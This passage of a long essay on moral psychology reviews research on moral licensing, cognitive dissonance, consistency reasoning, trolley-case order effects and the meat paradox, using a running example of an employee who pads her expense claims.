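The comparison is also between studies, so observed participants may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to being watched. A stricter test would check whether the effect depends on the same people seeing both acts, because Ana can't draw on a good reputation with someone who never saw her earn it. Ferguson and colleagues made a similar comparison. Studies with one audience for both acts averaged g = 0.04 and studies with two apparently separate audiences averaged −0.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many studies in the first group probably had no real audience, so this is a weak test of the idea that reputation matters.

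Foot-in-the-door studies are a more serious difficulty for explaining licensing by concern for reputation. Their participants usually deal with a person who asks them for help, so they have an audience, yet agreeing to one request makes them more likely to agree to the next. Concern for reputation could explain this too, since refusing someone you have just agreed to help looks bad. But then the explanation would predict licensing in some studies and consistency in others, and researchers would need to say in advance which to expect.

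Suppose Rotella and colleagues are right that a good deed affects the next act only when someone is watching. Then k in the formula would be negative in public and about zero in private. A k of zero would mean only that the last act makes no difference to the next one, which isn't enough to show that people have steady values in private and manage their reputations in public. Someone who cheats whenever she is alone also has a k of zero in private.

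The invented scores below are for three people who each do either a neutral task or a good deed and then have a chance to cheat. Higher scores mean more honest behaviour.

| | Alone, after neutral task | Alone, after good deed | Watched, after neutral task | Watched, after good deed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady value, no concern for reputation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Concern for reputation only | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
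| Steady value and concern for reputation | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The first person never licenses herself, so she doesn't fit Rotella and colleagues' finding. The other two fit it equally well, since both score a point lower after a good deed when someone is watching and neither changes when alone. A meta-analysis of licensing can't distinguish them, because it uses the difference between scores after the neutral task and after the good deed, which is the same for both. They differ in how honest they are when alone, which researchers would measure by testing their behaviour when nobody is watching.

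The third person's licensing also looks less like a moral lapse. She behaves better than usual until she has proved herself, then goes back to her usual 5. Rotella and colleagues similarly argue that keeping a good reputation is easier than earning one. If Ana is like this, her colleagues might notice that she is most scrupulous in her first weeks in a job and think her values have slipped since, when she is only trying less hard to impress them.

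Most people probably care about both honesty and reputation, in different proportions, and an average over thousands of participants can't show how many are closer to the second person than the third. Measuring that would take a large experiment that randomly assigns people to do a real good deed or a neutral task, and to act alone or in front of the same observer throughout. It would also have to compare people's honesty in private and in public, not only measure how much a good deed changes it.

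## Does dissonance reduction change values or only justify behaviour?

Suppose Ana paid $22 for a taxi last Friday and claimed $30. She thinks of herself as honest, so she now has two conflicting thoughts. Leon Festinger, an American social psychologist, proposed in 1957 that such conflicts cause discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, and that people try to get rid of it. In the textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues explain that two thoughts conflict in his sense if they are relevant to each other and the opposite of one follows from the other. "I am honest" conflicts with "I claimed more than I paid" but not with "I own a bicycle".

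Dissonance seems well suited to unifying a person's values, because it should arise whenever Ana's conduct conflicts with her principles and bother her until they agree. But she can make them agree in several ways.

### Ways to remove a conflict

| What Ana does | Her next expense claim | Her honesty at home and at work |
|---|---|---|
| Changes her behaviour: she pays back the $8 and stops padding | Accurate | Now the same |
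| Changes her attitude: she decides that rounding up a fare is acceptable | Padded | Still different |
| Adds a justification: she answers emails on Sundays without pay | Padded | Still different |
| Plays the matter down: it was only $8 | Padded | Still different |

Only changing her behaviour makes Ana consistent across situations. Changing her attitude would do so only if the new attitude also applied to what she tells her sister, but a new opinion about taxi fares is enough to remove the conflict. In the last three rows, she even gains a reason to keep treating the office differently.

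Festinger expected people to change whatever resists change least. Ana can't undo Friday's claim, and she would miss the money if she stopped, so her opinion is easiest to change. In a similar example from Buttlar and colleagues, Paul speaks passionately against cruelty to animals while eating a steak, and might reduce his discomfort by persuading himself that "ethical meat" does animals no real harm. He then keeps both his love of animals and his taste for steak. Buttlar and colleagues report that a registered replication has supported research on this "meat paradox". We can look to research on life stories to find out whether a justification that someone repeats for years can become a value that guides her.

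### Lying for a dollar

In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a boring task, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Afterwards the students rated how enjoyable the task had been on a scale from −5 to 5. The average rating was 1.35 among students who had lied for $1, −0.05 among those who had lied for $20, and −0.45 among those who hadn't lied. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, so the better-paid students felt little conflict. They thought the students paid $1 lacked a good reason and could no longer take back the lie, so those students changed their opinion of the task.

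Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. In this kind of induced-compliance experiment, students write an essay supporting a policy they oppose. The experimenter reminds half of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write. Students who feel free can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so their attitudes should change more. By the 1960s many researchers thought that dissonance changed attitudes only when people felt they had chosen to act.

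In the 1960s, Daryl Bem proposed a rival account, self-perception theory. Like dissonance theory, it predicts that one good deed leads to another, but it doesn't assume any discomfort. If you hear that a student was paid $1 to praise a task, you will probably conclude that he quite liked it, since few people would lie for so little. If he was paid $20, you can't tell. Bem argued that people judge their own attitudes in the same way, taking the circumstances into account. When he described the experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess the participants' opinions, their guesses followed the same pattern as the participants' real ratings.

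On Bem's account, Ana may notice that she rounds things up and conclude that she is relaxed about money, without ever feeling torn about the taxi fare. An attitude would then be partly a summary of behaviour, like the record Ana's friends keep of how she acts, though she might later act on that summary. This process doesn't obviously unify her values. Someone who tells the truth at home and pads her claims at work has evidence for two descriptions of herself, and she may use each in its own setting.

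### The replication in 39 laboratories

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest dissonance study so far. It was based on a 1983 experiment in which Croyle and Cooper had students who opposed a campus alcohol ban write in favour of it. That experiment found a very large effect of choice (d = 2.40), but with only ten students in each group.

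The new study recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. It went as follows:

1. In 37 of the laboratories, students rated several possible university policies at least a week beforehand, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). In most places the one that mattered was a rise in tuition fees.
2. In the laboratory, they read that a university committee was considering the rise and collecting arguments.
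3. Two groups received instructions to argue only in favour of it. A control group instead suggested other topics for committees to look into.
4. The experimenter told one of the two groups arguing for higher fees to begin. She reminded the other, and the control group, that taking part was voluntary, asked if they were willing and had them sign a form.
5. Everyone had up to five minutes to write, and then rated the fee increase again straight away.

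The main comparison included 3,822 students after the researchers excluded those who guessed the study's purpose, would soon leave the university or experienced some disturbance.

| Group | How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | Attitude to the policy before | Attitude afterwards | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded of their choice | 6.50 | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
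| Argued for the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics, reminded of their choice | 6.91 | 1.62 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

(The averages afterwards include some students who had given no earlier rating, so they don't quite match the changes.)

Students who heard the reminder felt much freer to refuse, but it had no effect on their attitudes. The difference between the two groups that argued for the policy was d = −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04, whereas earlier meta-analyses had put the effect at 0.51 and 0.81. Still, students who had freely written against their own view were more favourable to the policy than the control group (d = 0.26), so about 60% of them scored above the control group's average.

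The difference was small. The control group's ratings rose by nearly half a point even though those students hadn't argued for anything, probably partly because students who start near the bottom of a scale have little room to move down. The essay therefore accounts for about half a point. Students who had just argued for higher fees still rated them at 2.6 on average, well below the midpoint of 5, so most of them hadn't come to support them.

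Students who argued for the policy reported more discomfort than the control group (d = 0.22) and more inner conflict (d = 0.58). This counts against self-perception as the whole explanation, because Bem's account involves no bad feeling. But the students who felt most uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the policy than the others, and allowing for their feelings didn't shrink the effect of the essay. The results therefore don't show that discomfort caused students to change their minds. They don't rule out Festinger's account either, because students were asked about discomfort at the end, when those who had changed their minds might have remembered less of it.

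Vaidis and colleagues also consider self-persuasion. Somebody who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find that one or two are good. This explains the effect without appealing to choice, discomfort or pressure to be consistent. I find it hard to see what in the data counts against it.

Sleegers said in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, an Association for Psychological Science news report, that the effect of the essay tends to support dissonance theory's core hypothesis. But the effect fits self-persuasion equally well.

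### The critics and the reply

The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who defend the theory, objected that the students whom the experimenter told to write hadn't felt compelled. The students rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, near the middle of the scale. The theory predicts that students who felt fairly free would change their attitudes too, and they did. The Harmon-Joneses repeated the point in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a Psychology Today post that the aggregator QOSHE reprinted. They added that Croyle and Cooper had found the effect in only one of their two experiments, which made theirs an odd study to replicate. They also cite, as perhaps the best proof that people shift their attitudes to match their behaviour, a finding that the language model GPT-4o does so, and does so more when given a choice. But the model could have picked up the pattern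 from textbooks that describe the experiments.

Other critics reanalysed the data by how free each student had felt, regardless of what the experimenter had told them. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, found that students who argued for the policy shifted their attitudes to match the essay only if they reported high freedom of choice. According to the Harmon-Joneses, D. A. Lishner also found that students who felt freer changed their attitudes more.

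The replicators' reply, *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), points out that nine earlier studies had reported even higher feelings of freedom in the low-choice group, yet were still interpreted as support for the theory. The reanalysis is also correlational. A student who detests the fee increase may both feel pushed into writing the essay and not change their mind afterwards, without either causing the other.

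The experiment gives a further reason to prefer that explanation. The reminder raised students' feeling of freedom by about two points on the nine-point scale. If feeling free makes people change their attitudes, the group that heard the reminder should have changed more, but it changed by only 0.03 points more. Strong prior attitudes would produce the correlation without any difference between the groups. Even if only a very low feeling of freedom prevents change, some difference should still have appeared, because more students must have felt that way in the group that heard no reminder.

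Another complaint, made in *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?*, is that the report mentions no pilot study, although Vaidis and colleagues do describe testing 15 essay topics in advance. The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that the short unrelated task before the essay might have made the conflict feel less important. Sleegers and colleagues answer that, if so, dissonance would rarely occur in ordinary life, because people are almost always in the middle of something else.

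Sleegers and colleagues also examined 104 earlier studies of this kind. The median study had 13.5 people in each group, the largest had 70, and none was preregistered. In groups of the median size, a difference is significant only if d is at least about 0.8, roughly the average effect reported in one earlier meta-analysis. Publication bias could therefore explain much of that reported effect, as it could with moral licensing. The replicators don't claim to have disproved the theory, since they tested only one procedure. But they think the effect of choice is weak at best, and the evidence supports them.

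### Choosing a kettle

Another classic dissonance procedure is the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of objects, such as household appliances, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically, they rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. Brehm proposed that choosing a toaster over a kettle, for example, conflicts with the thought that the kettle was just as good, so people come to think less of the kettle.

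In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen proved that the experiment can give this result even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, so a person who gives two objects the same rating rarely likes them equally. Suppose Ana gives both the toaster and the kettle a 6 but slightly prefers the toaster. She will tend to choose the toaster, and her second ratings will tend to reflect the preference that was already there but didn't appear in her first ratings.

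The size of the illusion is easy to work out. Write each rating as the true liking plus an error:

rating = true liking + error

Let true likings vary between objects with a variance of 1, and let errors also have a variance of 1, both following bell curves. Among objects that all received the same first rating, the true likings still have a variance of 0.5. The difference between two of them, D, therefore has a variance of 1. If Ana picks the one she truly likes more, her second ratings will favour it by the average size of D without its sign:

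average of |D| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.8

The gap between the two objects is zero in the first ratings and about 0.8 points in the second, although Ana's liking for each object never changed. Chen and Risen supported the proof with an experiment in which people rated the objects twice before choosing. The gap appeared there too, before the choice could have affected the ratings.

*Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, a plan for a new analysis of the multi-laboratory data, notes that such concerns also affect earlier comparisons between cultures, which mostly relied on free choice. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing people who rate the objects before and after choosing with people who rate them twice before choosing, or by having people choose without knowing which object is which. In 2021 Enisman and colleagues combined studies with such designs and concluded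 that choosing changes preferences rather than merely revealing them.

An experiment with faces supports the same conclusion. Johansson (2013) had people pick the more attractive of two faces and sometimes used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps. When they later chose between the same pairs again, they picked the originally rejected faces more often and rated them as more attractive. Chen and Risen's problem should work against this result, since people's true preferences favoured the face they first chose. But a different bias is possible, because people probably miss a swap most easily when they hardly prefer either face, and in those pairs they are also most likely to choose differently the second time.

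Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, applied the trick to politics, leading people to believe that they had earlier given answers they hadn't. People who accepted a false answer as their own moved towards it, which shows how easily a person can become consistent with an answer they never gave. A mistaken belief about what they thought changed their minds, which is closer to Bem's account than to Festinger's.

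These experiments show that people adjust single attitudes, such as a liking for a kettle or an opinion on a tax, to fit what they have done or believe they have done. These attitudes are not values. In Ana's case, the adjustment would probably drive her values further apart, because each padded claim would make padding seem a little more acceptable, and each honest talk with her sister would make honesty at home seem a little more important. Fitting each attitude to the related behaviour preserves any inconsistencies in how a person behaves.

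### Prophets, conscripts and fraternities

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is a famous field study of a small group that expected a flood to destroy much of the world in December 1954. The researchers and their assistants had joined the group under false pretences. They reported that when no flood came, the believers who had sacrificed the most held on to their beliefs more firmly and started to seek converts.

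Thomas Kelly challenged this in 2025, using newly opened papers from Festinger's archive. He argued that the group had looked for converts well before the predicted date, and that it broke up soon after the prophecy failed. The Harmon-Joneses reply that Festinger never said stronger belief would always follow a failed prophecy, or that it would last, and that he and his co-authors had set out five conditions for it. They also point to a controlled study in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God afterwards expressed stronger belief in his divinity. The reply is a fair defence of the theory, but if stronger belief need not last, the case is poor evidence that dissonance gives people stable convictions.

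*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the multi-laboratory replication, combines this archival work with studies of conscription and hazing. It concludes that people whom a state or a group puts through something hard don't come to justify it as dissonance researchers would expect. Military service doesn't make conscripts' attitudes more favourable, and fraternity members who go through more hazing don't feel more solidarity with their fraternity.

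Conscription is a weaker test than it looks. The law forces conscripts to serve, so researchers who stress choice would expect them to feel little dissonance. Conscription is more of a problem for anyone who concludes from the fee essays that acting against one's attitude is enough to change it, even without a choice. If five minutes of writing can change attitudes, a year of military service should change them more. Self-persuasion would explain the difference, because the students had to think of arguments and conscripts don't.

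Hazing tests the theory more directly. Fraternity members choose to join, and some suffer for it, so the theory predicts that they will persuade themselves membership is worth the suffering. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that women who went through a more embarrassing initiation liked a dull discussion group more. The fraternity research suggests that this effect may not carry over to groups people live in, where they have months to find out what the other members are like. Hazing isn't assigned at random, though, and fraternities with little solidarity might haze more.

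### When people notice their own hypocrisy

Two other procedures put pressure on people to act on something they already value. In induced hypocrisy, people argue publicly for a behaviour they believe in and then recall times when they failed to do it. Because they have just recommended it to others, they can't easily decide that it doesn't matter, so the easiest way left to reduce the dissonance is to change their behaviour.

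In a 1992 experiment, researchers approached women leaving a university swimming pool in California during a water shortage. Some women both signed a poster urging others to take shorter showers and answered questions that made them think about the water they wasted. They then took shorter showers than women the researchers had not approached. Women who did only one of the two things fell in between, so a plain reminder may account for some of the effect. Each group had only about 20 women.

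In 2019, Daniel Priolo and his colleagues combined three decades of such experiments and found that, on average, the procedure moved people's intentions and behaviour towards what they had advocated. Their average could be too high if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, as probably happened with the essay experiments. Still, this is the version of dissonance that could do what consolidation requires, because people change their behaviour to fit the value. If Ana recorded a talk for new staff on honest expense claims and then had to list her own padded ones, she would probably pad less for a while. The experiments mostly measure the behaviour that people have just advocated, so they give no reason to think she would also be more truthful with her sister.

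Milton Rokeach came closest to testing whether such pressure can change values themselves. In experiments from the late 1960s, he had students rank 18 values by their importance to them. He then showed some of them that earlier students at their university had ranked freedom at the top and equality well down the list. He suggested that those earlier students cared a great deal about their own freedom but less about other people's, and showed that students who ranked equality low also had less sympathy for civil rights demonstrators. The students could compare this with their own rankings. A control group ranked the values without being given any of this information.

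More than a year later, the students who had seen the comparison still ranked equality higher than the control group did. Their attitudes to civil rights had also become more favourable, and more of them responded to a letter from the NAACP, a civil rights organization, inviting them to join. The letter came months after the experiment and had no obvious connection to it, so they had little reason to answer it to please Rokeach.

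Rokeach thought students changed because the comparison made them dissatisfied with themselves, which resembles Blasi's account of moral identity. But a student who sees that he values freedom mostly for himself could also resolve the conflict by caring less about freedom, or by deciding that equality is a different matter. Rokeach's comments and the politics of the time both made caring more about equality the obvious answer. The control group lived through the same years, so the politics can't explain the difference between the groups, but the procedure might have much less effect on a value that nobody around the student shares.

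These changes lasted longer, spread further and concerned broader values than any others in dissonance research. But the results are half a century old, and no replication as large as the one of the fee essays seems to have tested them. Since the effect of choice did not hold up when it was retested, there is considerable doubt about how large these changes were.

Even if we take the studies at face value, they depend on someone else pointing out the conflict. Rokeach drew up the comparison and told the students what it meant, and the researchers at the pool asked about wasted water. Nobody does this for Ana when she fills in her expenses.

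## What do people do when their own moral judgments conflict?

Dissonance researchers mostly study conflicts between what people do and what they think. But two moral judgments can also conflict, even when a person regrets nothing she has done. For example, Ana might be furious that a neighbour keeps his dog in a crate too small for it to turn around in, yet see nothing wrong with buying ham from pigs that may have lived the same way. If she considers the two cases together, she will need either a reason for judging them differently or a new opinion about one of them.

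### Looking for a relevant difference

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described this kind of thinking in 2012 and called it consistency reasoning. It begins, in words quoted in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), a critique of their work, with cases that are "by one's own lights, similar in morally relevant respects" but that a person judges differently. She can put up with the inconsistency, and lose any claim to a good reason for either judgment, or she can revise "the less tenable response". For Ana, the procedure would go like this:

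1. She compares the two cases. Both animals can feel pain, somebody has shut each of them in a crate for human benefit, and she condemns only one of the crates.
2. She looks for a difference that would justify this.
3. She tries each difference on another case. If it really matters morally, it should change her judgment there too.
4. If no difference passes, she revises the judgment she holds less firmly. If one does, she keeps both judgments and has a new distinction.

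| Difference Ana proposes | Case that tests it | What she thinks of the crate in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs are more intelligent than pigs | A dog that never learns anything | Still wrong, so the difference fails |
| The dog is a member of a family | A stray | Still wrong, so the difference fails |
| Farmers breed pigs for food | A dog that somebody bred for food | Still wrong, so the difference fails |
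| Dogs trust people, who have encouraged them to | A pig that Ana raised by hand | Wrong for this pig too, so the difference holds |

Step 3 separates real distinctions from excuses. If Ana accepts that trust is what matters, she can keep eating ham from pigs that no one has befriended, but she also commits herself to judgments she didn't set out to make. She must protect a hand-raised pig, and a feral dog that trusts nobody might still be a counterexample. The trust principle would also fit well with the idea that lying is wrong only towards people who trust her personally. Ana would then have one principle covering how she treats her pets, what she eats, and how honest she is with her sister and on her expenses, and she would not have to change anything she does.

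Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, also use the example of pets and farm animals, and think that many vegetarians have reasoned in this way. They describe this reasoning as mostly social. For example, a friend who knows that you love dogs points out how much a factory farm resembles dog fighting. You reply that dogs are clever, and she tells you about a clever pig. On her own, Ana might have stopped at the first row of the table.

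They accept that people often invent reasons to defend what they already think, but argue that invented reasons can still have effects later. People who give a reason to a friend often feel obliged to live up to it. If Ana tells her friend that it is wrong to eat intelligent animals, she may later find it awkward to order octopus, because octopuses are intelligent.

### Small shifts in trolley cases

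Campbell and Kumar's evidence for consistency reasoning comes from trolley cases, in which a person can save five people from a runaway trolley at the cost of one life. Most people think it is permissible to pull a lever that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but wrong to push a large man in front of it. In a 2012 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, people who judged the pushing case first were more likely to rate the two cases alike. Campbell and Kumar think these people saw no relevant difference between the cases and adjusted their view of the lever to match their view of the push.

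The order of two questions shouldn't affect people's answers, but it does, even among professional philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* treats these order effects as lapses of clear thinking. However, the researchers did not test whether anybody had looked for a relevant difference between the stories. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* mentions other explanations. For instance, the pushing story may draw attention to a chain of causes that people then also notice in the lever story.

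The shift was also small. Judging the push first moved ratings of the lever by about half a point on a seven-point scale. That might still matter if people reason repeatedly and the shifts add up. Someone who starts at 6 would reach 2 after eight rounds if nothing faded in between. But if half of the accumulated shift fades before each new round, the total can never exceed one point. The 2024 critique points out that nobody has measured how often people reason like this in daily life, or followed the same people long enough to see whether their changes last.

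### One counterexample to a principle

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, followed people for six hours. They chose a principle that most people strongly endorse: when lives are at stake, people should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many as possible. Then they used a story that conflicts with it, in which a doctor could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong.

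In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged six short stories, some moral and some not. One group read the transplant story last, and the control group never read it. Everyone then rated six statements, starting with the principle, on a slider without numbers, so that they could not easily remember their answers. No one told them that the story and the principle conflicted. About six hours later, 67 of them came back, judged some other stories and rated the principle again.

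People who had read the transplant story agreed less with the principle than the control group did, both immediately afterward (d = 0.79) and six hours later (d = 0.59). If ratings were normally distributed, the six-hour difference means that about 72% of the control group rated the principle above the transplant group's average.

Horne and colleagues then tested whether people revise the principle without being asked about it. The second experiment had 373 participants, of whom 117 remained in the final sample. Some of them rated the principle only in the evening. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen person from the control group would agree with the principle more than a randomly chosen person who had read about the transplant. If there were no effect, this would be 50%.

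| When people rated the principle | Chance that the control participant agreed more |
|---|---|
| Straight after the stories | 82% |
| Six hours later, having also rated it earlier | 80% |
| Six hours later, for the first time | 67% |

The bottom row is the most interesting but also the least certain. It suggests that people noticed the conflict and acted on it without prompting, but it compares 27 people with 26, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. In both experiments, about two-thirds of the participants never returned. Those who did had given much the same first ratings as the others, though in the second experiment the difference was close to statistically significant in each group (p = 0.10 and 0.09).

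People may also have clarified the principle without changing any value. Someone who agrees with "whatever means necessary" may be picturing a fire engine running red lights, then realize from the transplant story that the words also cover murder. Horne and colleagues admit that people could read the statement in this weaker way, but think this less likely. Lerner et al. (2013) cite research suggesting that people often accept false universal statements, such as "All ducks lay eggs", even though drakes don't. If people use "always" as loosely in moral statements, they can drop it after a single counterexample without giving up anything they cared about.

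This result fits poorly with the idea that reflection unifies a person's values. A principle about saving lives applies to many situations, so it could connect a person's judgments about them. But in these experiments, people became more coherent by believing the principle less and keeping their reaction to one particular case.

Pointing out an inconsistency also seems to work less well on a live political issue. Miske, Schweitzer and Horne (2019), in *What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?*, gave 405 people three arguments against the death penalty. One group read statistics about deterrence, cost and retribution. The other read arguments that the usual reasons for the death penalty conflict with people's other beliefs, such as the belief that cost should not decide whether someone lives or dies. On a seven-point scale, agreement with three statements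 in favour of the death penalty fell by 0.68 in the first group and by 0.25 in the second. The study had no control group, so part of each fall may come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Statistics had the least advantage on retribution, the attitude that depends least on facts.

### A model with two beliefs

Consistency reasoning is deliberate. Some psychologists think that beliefs also adjust to each other without much deliberation, through what they call coherence. Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell applied this idea to morality in 2016. In their account, Ana's beliefs about how pigs live affect whether she thinks ham is wrong, and her view of ham also affects what she believes about how pigs live. Her beliefs adjust in this way until they fit together reasonably well.

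Jonas Dalege and colleagues made a similar idea precise with a model from physics. A person accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each belief, much as a small magnet points up or down, and links between beliefs make them more likely to match or to differ. Each combination of beliefs has an energy, and those with lower energy are more comfortable and so more likely. Paying attention to an issue strengthens the links.

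Let A be "eating meat is fine" and C be "meat causes needless suffering". Taste, habit and family meals all push Ana towards A, so give it a support of 0.8. She has read an article or two about farms, so give C a support of 0.3. The energy is:

E = −w·A·C − 0.8A − 0.3C

The link w is negative because the two beliefs conflict. Let w be −0.1 when Ana hardly thinks about the matter and −1 when her friend has made her think hard about it. If she accepts both beliefs while paying little attention, the energy E is 0.1 − 0.8 − 0.3 = −1.0. The shares below assume that the probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−E). They can be read as how a thousand people with exactly Ana's supports would divide among the combinations.

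| What Ana believes | Energy at low attention | Energy at high attention | Share at low attention | Share at high attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat is fine and causes needless suffering | −1.0 | −0.1 | 49% | 15% |
| Meat is fine and doesn't cause needless suffering | −0.6 | −1.5 | 33% | 61% |
| Meat isn't fine and causes needless suffering | 0.4 | −0.5 | 12% | 22% |
| Meat isn't fine, though it doesn't cause needless suffering | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5% | 2% |

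When Ana pays little attention to the conflict, her most comfortable position is to hold both beliefs. When she pays close attention, it is to keep eating meat and stop believing in the suffering. The change comes once the link between the beliefs is stronger than 0.3, the support for the weaker belief. Ana then restores consistency by giving up a factual belief. The two beliefs conflict only because she thinks that causing needless suffering is wrong, and she still thinks so, but she no longer applies that principle to eating meat.

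In this model, about 2.7 people give up the factual belief for every one who gives up meat, at both levels of attention. Attention makes people more consistent but doesn't affect how they resolve the conflict, which depends on the supports. If Ana had visited a farm and the support for C had risen to 1.2, close attention would most often lead her to give up meat.

Ana's starting point also matters. Suppose she had already stopped eating meat for some other reason, perhaps because she lived with a vegetarian. At high attention her energy would be −0.5, and changing either belief alone would raise it. She would tend to keep both beliefs, whereas someone with the same supports who still ate meat would tend to deny the suffering. Both views would be coherent, and the difference between them would come more from whom the two people lived with than from their values.

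All this assumes that attention strengthens the link but not the supports. If thinking about meat also made Ana proportionally more aware of how much she likes it, the ranking of the four positions would not change. Attention would only make her more likely to hold the position that already ranked highest.

### Facts that follow verdicts

People do seem to bend facts to fit their moral judgments. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, describe a survey by Liu and Ditto of more than 1,500 people about the death penalty, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching teenagers about condoms. The researchers first asked whether each practice was right or wrong regardless of its consequences, then about its costs and benefits. On all four issues, the more immoral people thought a practice was, the fewer benefits and the more costs they expected.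 Few people said that a practice was wrong but effective.

They found the same pattern with the trolley. People who thought it wrong to push the large man also thought him less likely to stop the trolley, and expected him to suffer more pain. The story gives no reason to connect these judgments.

These are correlations, and a person might reasonably oppose the death penalty because she thinks it doesn't deter murderers. So Liu and Ditto gave people essays arguing that the death penalty is right or wrong in itself, without mentioning its effects. The essays changed both people's moral views and their factual beliefs. Those who came to see the death penalty as more immoral became more likely to think that it kills innocent people and fails to prevent crime. Liu and colleagues' account gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much the factual beliefs changed. They also argue that people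 adjust their factual beliefs because moral intuitions are difficult to change, which seems slightly inconsistent with an experiment in which an essay changed people's moral views. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, use the term "factualization" for constructing such factual-looking justifications.

The model implies that just thinking about a value should bring people's beliefs about facts into line with it. *Motivated political reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2025) reports an experiment close to a test of this, using data collected from 1,863 Americans in January 2020. One group of 385 answered questions about their values on six issues, including animal welfare, abortion and migration, just before answering questions about related facts. Another group of 375 answered only the questions about facts. Overall, the two groups gave almost identical answers about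 the facts. But among those asked about their values first, people on the left and people on the right had each moved towards the average belief of their own side, even though they had received no new information.

This supports the part of the model in which attention creates consistency, but it is less clear what people were becoming consistent with. They moved towards their political camp, perhaps because the questions reminded them which camp they belonged to. Ana could move towards her friends' opinions about farming in the same way.

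### The meat paradox

Research on meat is the closest match to Ana's case. Brock Bastian and Steve Loughnan call it the meat paradox that most people care about animals and also eat them. In a 2010 experiment with Nick Haslam, they had people eat either dried beef or nuts. Those who had eaten beef then thought a cow deserved less moral consideration than those who had eaten nuts did. In a 2012 paper, they and their colleagues reported that people attribute less of a mind to animals they consider edible, and that meat eaters deny animals' minds more when reminded that meat involves suffering. In the terms of the model, the reminder strengthens the link, and people respond by dropping C.

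Edible animals may also seem mindless because cultures chose to eat the animals they already thought dim. That can't explain the effect of the beef, which the researchers assigned at random. The registered replication that Buttlar and colleagues cite supports at least part of this work. Kumar and May, who are optimists about reasoning, accept that many people who want to keep eating meat find reasons to believe that factory-farmed animals don't suffer.

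Some people change what they eat instead. Kumar and May describe an experiment in which Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned students in an ethics class to study either an argument for vegetarianism or an argument for giving to charity. The vegetarian argument was that causing pain is wrong without a good enough reason, and that factory farming causes it. All the students received vouchers for the campus dining hall, so the researchers could see what they bought rather than rely only on what they said about eating. In the following weeks, students who had studied the vegetarian argument bought slightly more meals without meat, and a later study by the same researchers found this again.

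### Which judgment gives way?

In the trolley and transplant experiments, people kept their firm reactions and revised views they held less strongly. Most people feel strongly that pushing a man to his death is wrong, but have no strong feelings about pulling a lever to divert a trolley. Few had ever needed to apply the principle of saving the most lives. When a deep value, such as not killing innocent people, conflicts with an opinion that nothing else in a person's life depends on, people tend to keep the value.

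People are more likely to keep the convenient judgment when they can doubt a fact that connects the value to the behaviour. Ana saw the dog in its crate and can't persuade herself that it was comfortable, but she has never seen the pigs. She can keep both her love of animals and her taste for ham by doubting that pigs suffer on farms. Miske and colleagues' results suggest that good information makes this harder. But pointing out the conflict without telling her anything about the farm gives her a motive to doubt that the pigs suffer there.

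What people would have to give up also matters. Moving a slider takes no sacrifice, whereas giving up meat would affect Ana every day. Barron and colleagues also told a group of 377 people, while they were answering, that they would have a chance to donate to charities working on the same issues. People who bend facts for convenience might have played down the problem to excuse themselves from donating, but these participants didn't. People may be more likely to bend facts to protect their habits or their idea of themselves than to save a small sum of money. Horne and colleagues suspect that people who have publicly stated a conviction will sooner deny that a case is relevant to it than revise it.

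This kind of explanation can easily become circular. If Ana gives up meat, we can say that her love of animals had more support, and if she decides that pigs don't mind, we can say that her taste for ham had more. Support explains her choice only if researchers measure it before the conflict. Horne and colleagues partly did this by choosing a principle and a case whose popularity they already knew, but they didn't measure how firmly each participant held them.

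Outside the laboratory, Kumar and May's best example is attitudes to gay people. Many straight people discovered that a friend or relative they already admired was gay, and concluded that if there was nothing wrong with this person, there was nothing wrong with gay strangers either. They had years of evidence about the person and saw them regularly, which made the person hard to doubt or ignore. Some people instead resolved the conflict by making an exception for the person and keeping their general view.

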